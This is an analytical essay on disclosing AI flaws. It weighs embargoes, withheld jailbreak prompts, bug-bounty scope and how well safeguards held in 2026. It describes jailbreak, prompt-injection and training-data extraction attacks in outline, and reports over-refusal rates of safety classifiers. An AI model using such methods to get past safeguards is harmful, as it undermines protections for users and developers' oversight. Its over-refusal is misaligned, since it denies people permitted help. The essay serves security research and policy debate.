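For behavioural flaws such as flattery, manipulation, deception, hate speech and poor handling of mental-health problems, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable time, and whether silence would help or harm the public.

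A leak in ChatGPT shows why developers need advance notice of security vulnerabilities. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, reported through Bugcrowd that a prompt injection had exposed personal and health information across user accounts. The report received the platform's highest priority rating and a $2,000 reward, and Bugcrowd lists the flaw as fixed. Such a leak is clearly a flaw, a malicious user could exploit it, and OpenAI could repair it. If Uzonyi had published the method before reporting it, anyone could have tried it, and the people whose information was at risk could have done very little to protect themselves.

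Suppose an evaluator finds that a chatbot tends to agree with users who describe delusions. Publishing this finding would not help an attacker, because the harm happens in ordinary conversations. The developer might need months of retraining to reduce the problem, and might never eliminate it. Families and doctors could act on a warning the day it appeared, and users could choose a different product. A 60-day embargo would protect the developer's reputation but leave vulnerable people uninformed. Transluce's policy would let the evaluator publish immediately.

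Many jailbreaks are harder to classify. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability, but its definition also requires a specific and feasible fix. If a developer can block individual prompts but cannot remove the weakness, it is unclear whether the jailbreak qualifies. The developer would get up to 60 days' notice if blocking prompts counted as a fix, but otherwise notice would be optional, even for an attack that could do serious harm. A separate exception lets Transluce withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, which reduces the danger but does not settle how long to wait before publishing.

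Experts have also classified the same flaw differently. Nasr and colleagues treated the extraction of ChatGPT's training data as a vulnerability and gave OpenAI the usual 90 days before publishing. Cattell and colleagues listed it as a systematic error, alongside an image classifier that mislabels people.

### Notice as a veto

Critics of coordinated disclosure worry that a company with advance notice will use it to prevent publication. It could keep asking for more time, insist that the behaviour is not a flaw, or demand a secrecy agreement before it accepts the report. If researchers test only where companies allow it, a company can also avoid bad findings by refusing permission. Carlini and colleagues tested their attack on five OpenAI models because these were the only commercial models they could get advance permission to test.

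Researchers usually set a deadline so that telling the developer first doesn't mean asking for its approval. They announce on the first day that the paper will appear in 60 or 90 days. As a penalty for uncooperative companies, Transluce may give no advance notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also follows AEF-1, does not let AI developers remove unfavourable findings from its results. The panel and the coordination centre would go further, because the company would no longer be the only judge of whether a flaw is real or an extension is justified.

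These replies are convincing when researchers use a model as any customer could, but weaker when evaluators need special access, such as to an unreleased model. Transluce acknowledges that it may sign non-disclosure agreements to get such access, and that these may prevent it from following its own policy. It promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. In such cases the company can have a veto over publication, and the evaluator has to decide whether the access is worth it.

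Companies may also have good reasons for asking researchers to leave something out. OpenAI asked the researchers to withhold the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was commercially sensitive. Readers did not need it to understand the attack, or to judge whether it worked, since OpenAI had confirmed the result. A request to hide which models were vulnerable would have been much harder to defend.

### Waiting when there is no fix

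Carlini's argument against waiting when a flaw has no fix is a more fundamental objection, and the ChatGPT case partly supports him. In their blog post, the researchers distinguish an exploit, a particular way of attacking a system, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. OpenAI could stop the exploit by filtering out one kind of request, but a filter did not fix the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorised a great deal of its training data and could be made to repeat it.

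Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* that OpenAI had patched the original attack but that the general problem remained. Their second attack used the service that lets customers train a model further on their own data. It recovered training text in more than 23% of attempts, and they thought it would be hard to stop without significant changes to that service. They also spent $113 to recover 23 training examples from one of the Gemini models, which Google released after the first paper came out.

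The 90-day wait led to a patch for one attack but delayed Nasr and colleagues' wider warning that companies should not use language models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards. A hospital deciding in September 2023 whether to train a model on patient records could have used that advice, which did not depend on anything OpenAI was doing.

The patch was still useful, because without it anyone who read the paper could have used the published method on ChatGPT to look for other people's details. Advocates of advance notice can reply that a company can usually reduce the harm without fully fixing the flaw. It can block the known method, watch for people who try it, or restrict a setting. These measures may take days rather than months, which is a reason to shorten the embargo rather than drop it.

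The researcher could also publish the warning before the method. In the ChatGPT case, the team might have announced in September that the model could leak its training data, and explained how in November. The early warning would have helped the hospital, but it might also have helped the people who had noticed the strange behaviour in August and did not yet know what it meant.

Transluce's rules for behavioural flaws address the objection more directly by letting the evaluator skip advance notice when a company has no realistic prospect of a fix. A fixed deadline is easier to enforce because nobody has to agree on how fixable the flaw is. When that judgement matters, the company has an incentive to say that a solution is close. Researchers can also give notice without promising to wait for a repair. Anthropic's rivals, for example, learned of its jailbreak before the public did, and Anthropic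 published while still looking for a better defence.

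## The case for withholding the details

An embargo delays the publication of an attack, but some researchers think that certain details should stay private even after the embargo ends. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) made a general argument for this view before ChatGPT was released. It asks when publishing AI research helps people prevent misuse more than it helps people commit it.

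Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, an early text generator. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security, and its critics drew their arguments from the same field. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of them also objected that software embargoes often last only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers were adopting conclusions that might hold only for software.

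Their framework covers only how publication affects deliberate misuse. Openness has other benefits, such as faster scientific progress, so a paper that does some harm to security could still be worth publishing.

### What attackers gain

Publishing an attack makes little difference to attackers who would have learned of it anyway, either by discovering it themselves or from other attackers. Where attackers share freely, one who is able to discover an attack can pass it on to many others.

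Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another team would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every team could make it. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Zou and colleagues defended their 2023 jailbreak release partly by saying that any dedicated team would have found the techniques. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, that defence supports publishing if the other team is a criminal gang, but not if it is another university laboratory. However, a researcher who follows the rule while everyone else publishes may delay attackers by only a few weeks.

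To benefit from a paper, attackers have to understand it and be able to use it. Some never look at research papers, and others would need money, equipment or skills that a paper can't supply. Even research meant for defence can help attackers, since a description of a detection system may show how to evade it.

A publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover its contents themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". If the researcher releases ready-made attack code, the zone extends down to "script kiddies", who run other people's tools without much expertise. It can also include quite capable teams, when the paper contains an idea that only a handful of leading scientists could have had. Leaving the code out of a paper hinders weaker attackers most, because stronger ones can write it themselves from the description.

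### What defenders gain

Defenders may also know about a problem already. News of one weakness is valuable if a system has many hidden ones, but a warning adds nothing if there is a single obvious way to misuse a technology.

When a publication tells defenders something new, its value to them depends on how many more people start working on a solution and whether a good one exists. A superficial change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be fundamental to the system. Sometimes defenders can't remove it but can detect attempts to exploit it, which may be enough to stop or deter attacks.

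The fix then has to reach everyone who needs it. A website's owner can do this by changing the code once, but locks have to be changed by hand. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks in buildings around the world. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, though publishing flaws was normal in the researcher's own field, computer security.

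### Why AI differs from ordinary software

Most software flaws do well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many customers receive it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers less protection.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI is often harder to defend against than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that habit.

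Automatic detection would help, but attackers can adapt to it. Grover is a model designed to write fake news. After researchers removed the articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector also trained on many of them. Detecting fake voices might also mean monitoring telephone calls and raising false alarms about genuine ones.

The defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers. They are more likely than most attackers to make a given discovery without help, so they may learn less from its publication than attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software security research does.

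This argument only partly applies to jailbreaks. A company can update its chatbot for everybody at once, much as a website's owner can update a site, though the update may block only the known prompts. And if someone uses the jailbreak to commit fraud, updating the chatbot does not change the victims' social habits.

### A hypothetical jailbreak

Suppose a researcher finds a block of text that gets a popular chatbot to write messages impersonating a person's bank. The text works in most attempts, and it also works on two rival chatbots. The researcher has to decide what to include in a paper.

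An organised gang with technical staff might find this jailbreak itself, but many small-time fraudsters could not. If the text were published, almost all of them could use it by pasting it into a chatbot. They would still need telephone numbers and an account to receive the money, but they would no longer have to write fluent, personal messages themselves, perhaps in a language they don't speak.

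The three developers need the exact text of the prompt to reproduce the problem, block the prompt and test later models. The researcher can send it to them privately. Banks need to know that convincing messages may soon become cheaper to produce, but they have no use for the prompt. Telling bank customers to distrust messages would help only a little, because they might then ignore genuine fraud warnings.

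Withholding the full text is hardest to justify when it comes to other researchers, because some of them might use it to find a better defence. A paper without it will probably also attract fewer people to the problem.

On balance, the researcher should publish that the attack exists, how often it works and which products it affects, but share its text only with the developers and with researchers who can show that they need it. If the text were already popular on a fraud forum, it would be better to publish it, because withholding it would protect few people and publishing it would let defenders outside the three companies study it.

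### How much to leave out

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that researchers can release basic findings, detailed results, code, data, trained models or easy-to-use tools, and that each helps different people. Someone who has found an attack on a deployed model can publish results without the prompts, outline the method but keep the code private, show everything to vetted researchers, or publish nothing.

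The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* combines several of these approaches. It tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, first on plain requests covering eleven kinds of harm and then on versions rewritten as jailbreaks. Its main measure, the resilience gap, is the drop in the percentage of acceptable answers from the plain requests to the jailbreaks. On average, unacceptable answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

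MLCommons published each model's overall grade and resilience gap, along with its scoring rules and the error rates of its automated evaluator. It published results for each kind of harm and each broad category of attack only as averages across the models. It kept private the names of the specific attacks, the finished prompts, the code and the evaluator's exact settings.

The secrecy denies attackers a ready-made, tested collection of attacks. The techniques are not new, since all the attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions.

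Because nobody can take back a published result, MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible. It judged each release by the worst realistic harm, not the most likely one. For each kind of harm, it considered how severe, widespread and reversible the damage could be, and whether the content had any lawful use. It also asked how sophisticated the likely attackers were and whether they lacked information or materials, since a jailbreak matters more when information is the main obstacle.

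MLCommons has different publication plans for two of the most sensitive categories. For weapons that could kill indiscriminately, it does not expect ever to publish anything more detailed than averages across all models. For sexual content involving children, it expects to publish results for individual models in future, after child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

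For now, MLCommons is withholding the results for individual models in all eleven categories because a member organisation persuaded it that such sensitive results need margins of error. The evaluator still makes too many mistakes for those margins to be reliable, and the benchmark has only 24 original requests for each kind of harm.

### Two ethics statements from 2026

Two papers from early 2026 withheld their working prompts but treated the developers very differently. The first, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026), came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It presented an automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards.

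The researchers told both companies at least six weeks before publication. Each company reproduced the attack with the institute's help and began working on mitigations. The paper explains the central idea but leaves out the code, the attack text and significant details of the method.

Davies and colleagues also tested whether leaving these out made a difference by watching experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper. They concluded that doing so would take substantial further research and development. Few researchers check their own redactions in this way. But the ethics statement does not give the number of engineers or how long they tried, so it is hard to judge how long the omissions would delay a determined attacker.

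The researchers still chose to publish because they thought the attack exploits fundamental properties of classifiers, so no single patch will remove the weakness, and that defenders of other AI systems should know about it. They also thought sophisticated attackers were probably already exploring similar ideas. They identified a practical defence as well, which was to monitor patterns across many requests instead of judging each one separately.

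Carlini regards an unpatchable flaw as a reason to publish immediately. Davies and colleagues also saw it as a reason to publish, but they still gave the companies notice and withheld what less capable attackers would need. Their approach fits the Goldilocks argument, since they thought the most capable attackers might already have the idea.

The other paper, *ADVERSA*, is by Harry Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher who tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the successful prompts but offered them on request to researchers seeking to replicate the work. The paper also leaves out descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks, though "verified AI safety researchers" can request summaries of them.

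Owiredu-Ashley notified none of the three companies, reasoning that the general approaches were already well known and that the tests had found no new technical vulnerability. That is a good reason not to impose an embargo, but a weaker reason not to tell the developers at all. The developers knew that such approaches existed, but they may not have known which wordings still worked on their current models. If the exact prompts were useful enough to attackers to justify withholding them, the developers could probably have used them too, and sending them would have taken very little effort.

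*ADVERSA* also comes with a public testing framework, which Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges people could use to look for weaknesses to exploit. Withholding a few prompts gives less protection when the same release helps people search for new ones. There was still a real case for releasing the framework, because its main purpose is to measure how models behave under repeated attack, and other researchers need it to check the results.

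### Pliny keeps one back

In July 2026 the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal technique but withheld it, despite having called public disclosure "a public service". Pliny's post alluded to the export controls that followed the reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 the month before, so the decision may have reflected concern about how governments would react as well as how criminals might use the technique.

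Withholding the technique kept it from people who would have copied it, but left the public with only Pliny's word that it worked. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny had made an earlier claim, soon after Fable 5's release in June, to have got past the model's safeguards. Anthropic denied that the examples Pliny posted proved a real jailbreak of the core safeguards, as VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reported. A few selected answers could not settle that dispute, and a claim with no examples is even harder to assess.

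### Checking what others cannot see

Critics can argue that the main scientific drawback of withholding details is that it makes even careful work harder to interpret. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, three of the five larger models gave fewer unacceptable answers under attack than they gave to plain requests. Those models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The evaluator may also have misjudged their answers. Outside readers cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the prompts and answers.

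Someone other than the finder can check the evidence privately. When Anthropic and OpenAI reproduced the institute's attack, their confirmation was credible because neither company had an obvious reason to invent a failure in its own safeguards. A company's denial is less credible because it has an interest in its safeguards appearing to work. MLCommons therefore recommends that researchers preserve their prompts, model versions, answers and scores for independent reviewers, so that nobody has to rely on the developer's word alone. It also suggests timestamped submissions, so that researchers can later prove they found something first.

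Checking an attack privately can establish that it works, but does less to help other researchers learn from it. Tramèr and colleagues argued that defences were badly tested partly because attack papers showed only the final attack. Researchers who withhold a working prompt can still help others learn by describing their failed attempts and how they measured success, as long as the description does not amount to instructions.

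### Who gets access

Letting vetted researchers see the full material creates another problem, because someone has to vet them. People at well-known laboratories can usually find a colleague to vouch for them, but a student at a small university who is good at finding flaws may have nobody. The two students who rebuilt GPT-2 were not established experts, and Owiredu-Ashley worked without institutional funding. Some companies also require a non-disclosure agreement, which may prevent researchers from reporting what they learn.

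The current arrangements do little to address this complaint. *ADVERSA* does not explain who decides whether a researcher is "verified". The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* promises access to authorised auditors and trusted researchers, but it mentions only one completed review, which an MLCommons member organisation carried out on the attack implementations.

Better rules could make access fairer. Whoever holds the material could publish the criteria for access, decide on each application by a fixed date, and let applicants appeal to someone independent of the developer. A reviewer with no track record could run tests on a secure computer without taking a copy of the prompts. Restrictions can also expire. Researchers initially had to email Grover's creators to get its larger version, but the team released it openly several months later. Some capable people would still miss out, but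 open publication would also give the material to attackers, because no one can vet who reads it.

### Protecting reputations

Companies can also call a finding too dangerous to publish when it is merely embarrassing. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* withholds its results for each model and kind of harm, so a school choosing a chatbot cannot use it to see which model gives the worst answers about self-harm. Its contributors include employees of Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind, which have a commercial interest in how models score.

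There is no sign that this determined what MLCommons published. It gave a technical reason for the omission, reported its evaluator's errors and graded all eight models publicly. Under its rules for this release, a provider could decline publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. Withholding details can also protect researchers' reputations, because others can't refute an attack they haven't seen.

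The risk is smaller if researchers withhold only what would help someone carry out the attack. Readers can rarely reproduce a jailbreak from just the model's name, how often its safeguards failed, when the company learned of the problem and whether it responded. That information can still direct attackers to the weakest product, but they can also find it by trying several chatbots, while a school usually has neither the time nor the expertise to do the same.

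## Whether flaws can be fixed and whether attackers would find them anyway

Much of the disagreement about disclosure depends on two factual questions. If telling a developer about an attack usually leads to a fix, waiting to publish protects people; otherwise, Carlini's case for publishing immediately is stronger. And if attackers would soon find the same attack themselves, an embargo or a withheld prompt gains defenders little time.

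### What fixing a model means

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can retrain it, change the classifiers around it, or restrict who uses it. In its system card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI describes doing all three to stop people from using the model for hacking.

In retraining, the developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests, including disguised ones, until it refuses them. Retraining can't remove the weakness entirely. CNAS explains that a model learns from its training examples roughly where the line between acceptable and forbidden requests lies. Better examples make the line more accurate, but the model will always misclassify some requests, and an attacker can search for them.

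Retraining can also make a model refuse harmless requests. A model retrained on many disguised requests for malicious software might turn away a student who asks how antivirus programs work. But developers can sometimes make a model safer while reducing such refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones.

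Developers can add or update a classifier without changing the model. For GPT-5.5, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If so, a second, slower model reads the answer and blocks it if it gives high-risk help. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology. Expert testers got the model to give dangerous answers, but the classifier identified the serious cases.

Classifiers use computing power and block some legitimate requests. An early version of Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related questions increased the computing power needed by 23% and refused 38 of every 10,000 requests in ordinary use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that a newer version used far less computing power and, when run on a month of real traffic without blocking anything, would have refused only 5 in 10,000. Some of those requests may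 have been attacks, so the rate of mistakes was probably lower. But on a service that handled 100 million requests a day, refusing 5 in 10,000 would still mean 50,000 refusals a day.

A classifier that catches more attacks usually catches more harmless requests too. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the safeguards cautious and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless requests. These mistaken blocks are a particular problem in cybersecurity, because people who protect systems often ask the same questions as people who attack them. Outside advisers told OpenAI to keep allowing much authorised research into software flaws, such as work on a researcher's own systems or on open-source code.

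Developers can also act against the people who use a jailbreak. OpenAI may give a suspicious account more restrictive settings, ask its owner to apply for an identity-checked programme for security professionals, or ban it. When someone uses the model through another company's app, the app can send OpenAI an identifier for that user, so that OpenAI can block them without cutting off the app's other users. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that it may affect people doing useful defensive work. A ban also doesn't fix the jailbreak, and the same person can try it again from a new account.

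None of this works for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone install it or delete the old one. Someone running a copy on their own computer can leave out any separate classifier and has no account for the developer to ban. A business that offers the model to its customers can add its own classifier, so a warning may still help it. But an attacker with a copy can keep using a working jailbreak indefinitely.

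### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google pays researchers for reporting many kinds of AI flaws, but its bug bounty has never covered jailbreaks. When Google extended the bounty to generative AI in October 2023, it listed jailbreaks as out of scope and said its products already had a separate channel for reporting such content (Google, 2023).

Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, gave Google's reasons in more detail. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact on other users is hard to judge. It is also hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, and stopping them all "may be completely infeasible".

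Google continued to exclude problems with a model's content when it launched a dedicated AI bug bounty programme in October 2025, with rewards of up to $20,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that the company said a reward programme was not "the right format" for these problems. Google has also said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

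Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that last claim. They say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

Both sides may be right, because they mean different things by a fix. Google is probably right that nobody can find and remove every jailbreak, but a developer can still block a reported jailbreak and others like it. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it reproduces the jailbreaks people report, acts against them and tests again. It needs the reports to do this, so the difficulty of a complete fix is a poor reason to turn them away.

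Google's other two reasons concern how much to pay and whom. Google could avoid both problems by accepting jailbreak reports without offering a reward, but Brown and Jaycox describe another difficulty that would remain. Because a model's answers vary, staff who can't reproduce a flaw can't tell whether the report is wrong or the flaw appears only once in a hundred attempts.

About one in six of the first 140 or so reports on Google's AI products led the company to change something. This was similar to the rate for its bounty programme as a whole, so Google did not find the AI flaws it accepted unusually hard to act on. But the figure doesn't measure how often Google could have fixed jailbreaks, since those were out of scope.

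### How well defences held in 2026

The most encouraging result for defenders came in January 2026 from Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic. They asked outside testers to get past the newer classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5. The testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To succeed, they needed a single technique that got answers to all eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Nobody succeeded in an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. The best attack, which took 30 hours to find, worked on more than five of the questions.

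This was a strong result, but it doesn't show that the classifiers were much better than the previous version. Testers made 569,000 attempts on that version and found five attacks that worked on more than five questions. At the same rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced fewer than two such attacks, so finding only one could easily have been luck. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the earlier version either. Experts outside the programme did find some, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

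In April, the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with hacking. In six hours of expert work, it developed a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it sent the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards stopped the attack. OpenAI reported that the final safeguards blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak confirmed in a separate series of outside tests.

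The two tests involved different companies, subjects and testers, and a model can be far better protected on one subject than another, so the results don't show that defences collapsed between January and April. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. He attributed the gap to the companies' investment in protecting against a few kinds of misuse. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also suggests that such investment works. It describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for some kinds of request. But the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

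Testers continued to find jailbreaks through the summer. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported that the institute needed only hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5, and days to extend it to longer tasks. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Penligent, a security company, says OpenAI's system card reports that the institute still found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its testing before launch. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

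In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company's new model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built its fixed sets of jailbreak tests from prompts designed to break earlier models. But half of the prompts in those sets came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training, and Astra still refused most of them, so it had learned something more general than how to recognise attacks it had already seen.

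Indirect prompt injection also became less likely to work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, so the share that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. This greatly helps a person whose assistant reads a few suspicious emails, but an attacker who can send the same hidden instruction to thousands of people may still succeed with some of them.

These results suggest that reporting a jailbreak to a developer usually has a limited effect. The developer can block that attack and make similar ones harder, and it can test new models for the old attack, as OpenAI says it does. But other skilled people may find a new jailbreak within hours or days. Reporting therefore helps protect people from a known attack while it still works, but it doesn't justify withholding the attack from publication until the model is secure.

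### Finding the same flaw twice

A long embargo isn't justified, even for a good fix, if attackers find the flaw before the developer finishes fixing it. This nearly happened with ChatGPT in August 2023, when other people noticed the behaviour that Nasr and colleagues were about to report.

Automation makes it more likely that the same attack will be discovered independently. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new attacks on language models by themselves, and two agents built on different companies' models independently came up with the same idea. However, agents did much worse without a library of published attacks to work from. Publishing a method in full may therefore help automated searches as well as human readers, which is a new argument for withholding code.

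An attacker doesn't need to find the same jailbreak, however. If a model has a practically unlimited number of them, as Brown and Jaycox suggest, two people searching separately may rarely find the same one, but each may find one that works. Keeping a particular jailbreak secret then hinders skilled attackers very little and stops only people who could not have found any jailbreak themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework gives most weight to these people, and there may be many of them.

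The time it takes to find a jailbreak gives a rough idea of how much secrecy would hinder attackers. If a government team of specialists needs six hours, a well-funded criminal group can probably find it too, perhaps in a few weeks. Publishing a technique that hundreds of people failed to find over 1,700 hours would give attackers something they would struggle to get otherwise. But the first finder may have been lucky, and a technique that took months to discover may be obvious to anyone who knows it exists.

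### Open-source maintainers and the embargo

Open-source maintainers have started arguing about whether embargoes still make sense. Their debate concerns ordinary software flaws that researchers find with the help of AI, but it raises the same question of whether others would find the flaws anyway.

Jeremy Stanley's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) began the discussion on 28 April on a public mailing list for open-source security. Stanley coordinates how large projects handle vulnerabilities, and those projects were receiving a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find the flaws these researchers reported, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. He also worried that AI companies might train on researchers' conversations with models, and that a model could later help someone else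 find the same flaw.

His second reason was the workload. In a message the next day, Stanley wrote that his projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but their procedures were "bursting at the seams". An embargo restricts the work to a small group who can keep a secret. If maintainers work in public instead, anyone can help write the patch, but attackers can also watch the work.

Greg Dahlman replied that how easily others could find a flaw depends on how much it cost to discover. Others can easily find a flaw that someone found by running a small, free model on a home computer, but not one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. He thought the worry about training data was mostly misplaced, because the list allowed embargoes of at most 14 days, much less time than companies take to train a new model.

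He also argued that dropping embargoes would not produce patches any faster. Language models have made it much easier to find flaws, but they have not improved as much at writing secure code. If maintainers treat every report as a public emergency, they will keep interrupting one repair to start another. This is a serious objection to Stanley's workload argument, because publicity puts more pressure on maintainers without necessarily adding people who can do the work.

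Several others wanted to go further than Stanley. Willy Tarreau wrote that he was increasingly treating flaws found with language models as already public. He also said that embargoes "now play against security", because users remain exposed while maintainers wait. Renaud Allard, who quoted that passage in his reply, thought embargoes had always been a poor idea. In May, Alan Coopersmith added that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used programs that look up internet addresses seemed to agree with Stanley.

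In May, Jacob Bachmeyer pointed out that several groups using language models had reported the same flaw while the first report was still under embargo. He argued that a malicious person with a similar model could have found it too, and would not have told anyone. He thought maintainers should refuse an embargo if it would slow the repair.

A contributor writing as ROI AI disagreed. They had reported about a dozen flaws to OpenStack, an open-source cloud-computing project that Stanley helps coordinate, and said Stanley had not called any of them invalid or a duplicate. They thought people were exaggerating how often researchers find the same flaw. They were also unhappy that OpenStack had made one of their serious reports public, and said they would not have submitted it if they had known.

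Neither side's evidence shows how common rediscovery is. Bachmeyer's example proves that it happens. ROI AI's dozen reports suggest that it doesn't happen every time, but that is a small sample from one project, and the maintainers would not know about a duplicate that an attacker had kept secret. ROI AI also pointed out that some researchers will stop reporting flaws if they expect a project to publish their reports immediately, which opponents of embargoes tend to overlook.

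The argument about workload applies less to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They have paid staff, already keep their code private and can update the models they host without revealing the change, so keeping a flaw secret adds little work to fixing it. But the argument about rediscovery applies to them as much as to anyone, because a company that takes 90 days to block a jailbreak that others could find in an afternoon leaves people exposed for most of that time.

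### When delay is worth it

Delay is most clearly justified when the developer can repair the flaw completely and users can't protect themselves. The leak between ChatGPT accounts that Uzonyi reported is a good example. An embargo should still end soon after the fix, or earlier if there are signs that somebody else has found the flaw.

The finder of a universal jailbreak that elicits dangerous help should also delay publishing it for a while, even though the developer can't remove the underlying weakness. The developer needs time to block the known version, and people who can't find jailbreaks themselves gain a lot from a ready-made one. A few weeks is easier to justify than 90 days, since the block may take only days and skilled attackers may find the jailbreak within weeks. The finder might reasonably wait longer if the jailbreak was very hard to discover, or if products built on the model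 are slow to receive the fix. After that, the finder can describe the attack without releasing the prompt, because a block on one prompt may not stop a slightly altered version.

There is much less reason to delay disclosing a general weakness, such as the fact that hidden text can mislead an AI agent. Attackers already know about this problem, and developers have been reducing it for years without eliminating it, so waiting for a complete fix could mean never disclosing it.

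For an open-weight model, an embargo can't lead to a fix for the copies people already have. A short private warning may help businesses that run the model add a classifier, and may help the developer with its next release, but waiting longer protects almost nobody. The finder still has to decide whether to publish the working prompt. Because existing copies will stay vulnerable to it, the case for permanently withholding the prompt is stronger than it is for a model that its developer can update.

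## Whether developers accept and act on reports

An embargo protects people only if the developer has a way to receive the report and acts on it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) is the first systematic study of how AI companies' disclosure policies address AI flaws.

They started with product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research firm. This gave them 264 companies, ranging from OpenAI and Google to sellers of data-science software. The list did not include firms that merely put a chatbot on their website. For each company, they looked for a disclosure policy in security.txt files, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found 168 documents, some of them little more than an email address. For the companies whose policies mentioned AI, they also used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025.

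### What the policies cover

Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that develop models, only 8% had no channel and about half mentioned AI.

Some policies that mention a type of flaw do so in order to exclude it. Piao and colleagues counted how often policies mentioned each type and how often they accepted reports of it:

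| Type of flaw | Mentions in policies | Mentions that accept it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

These percentages come from very few companies. The 27% for jailbreaks means three companies accepted them and eight refused. Those three are only about 1% of the full sample, but most of the other companies had no stated position on jailbreaks.

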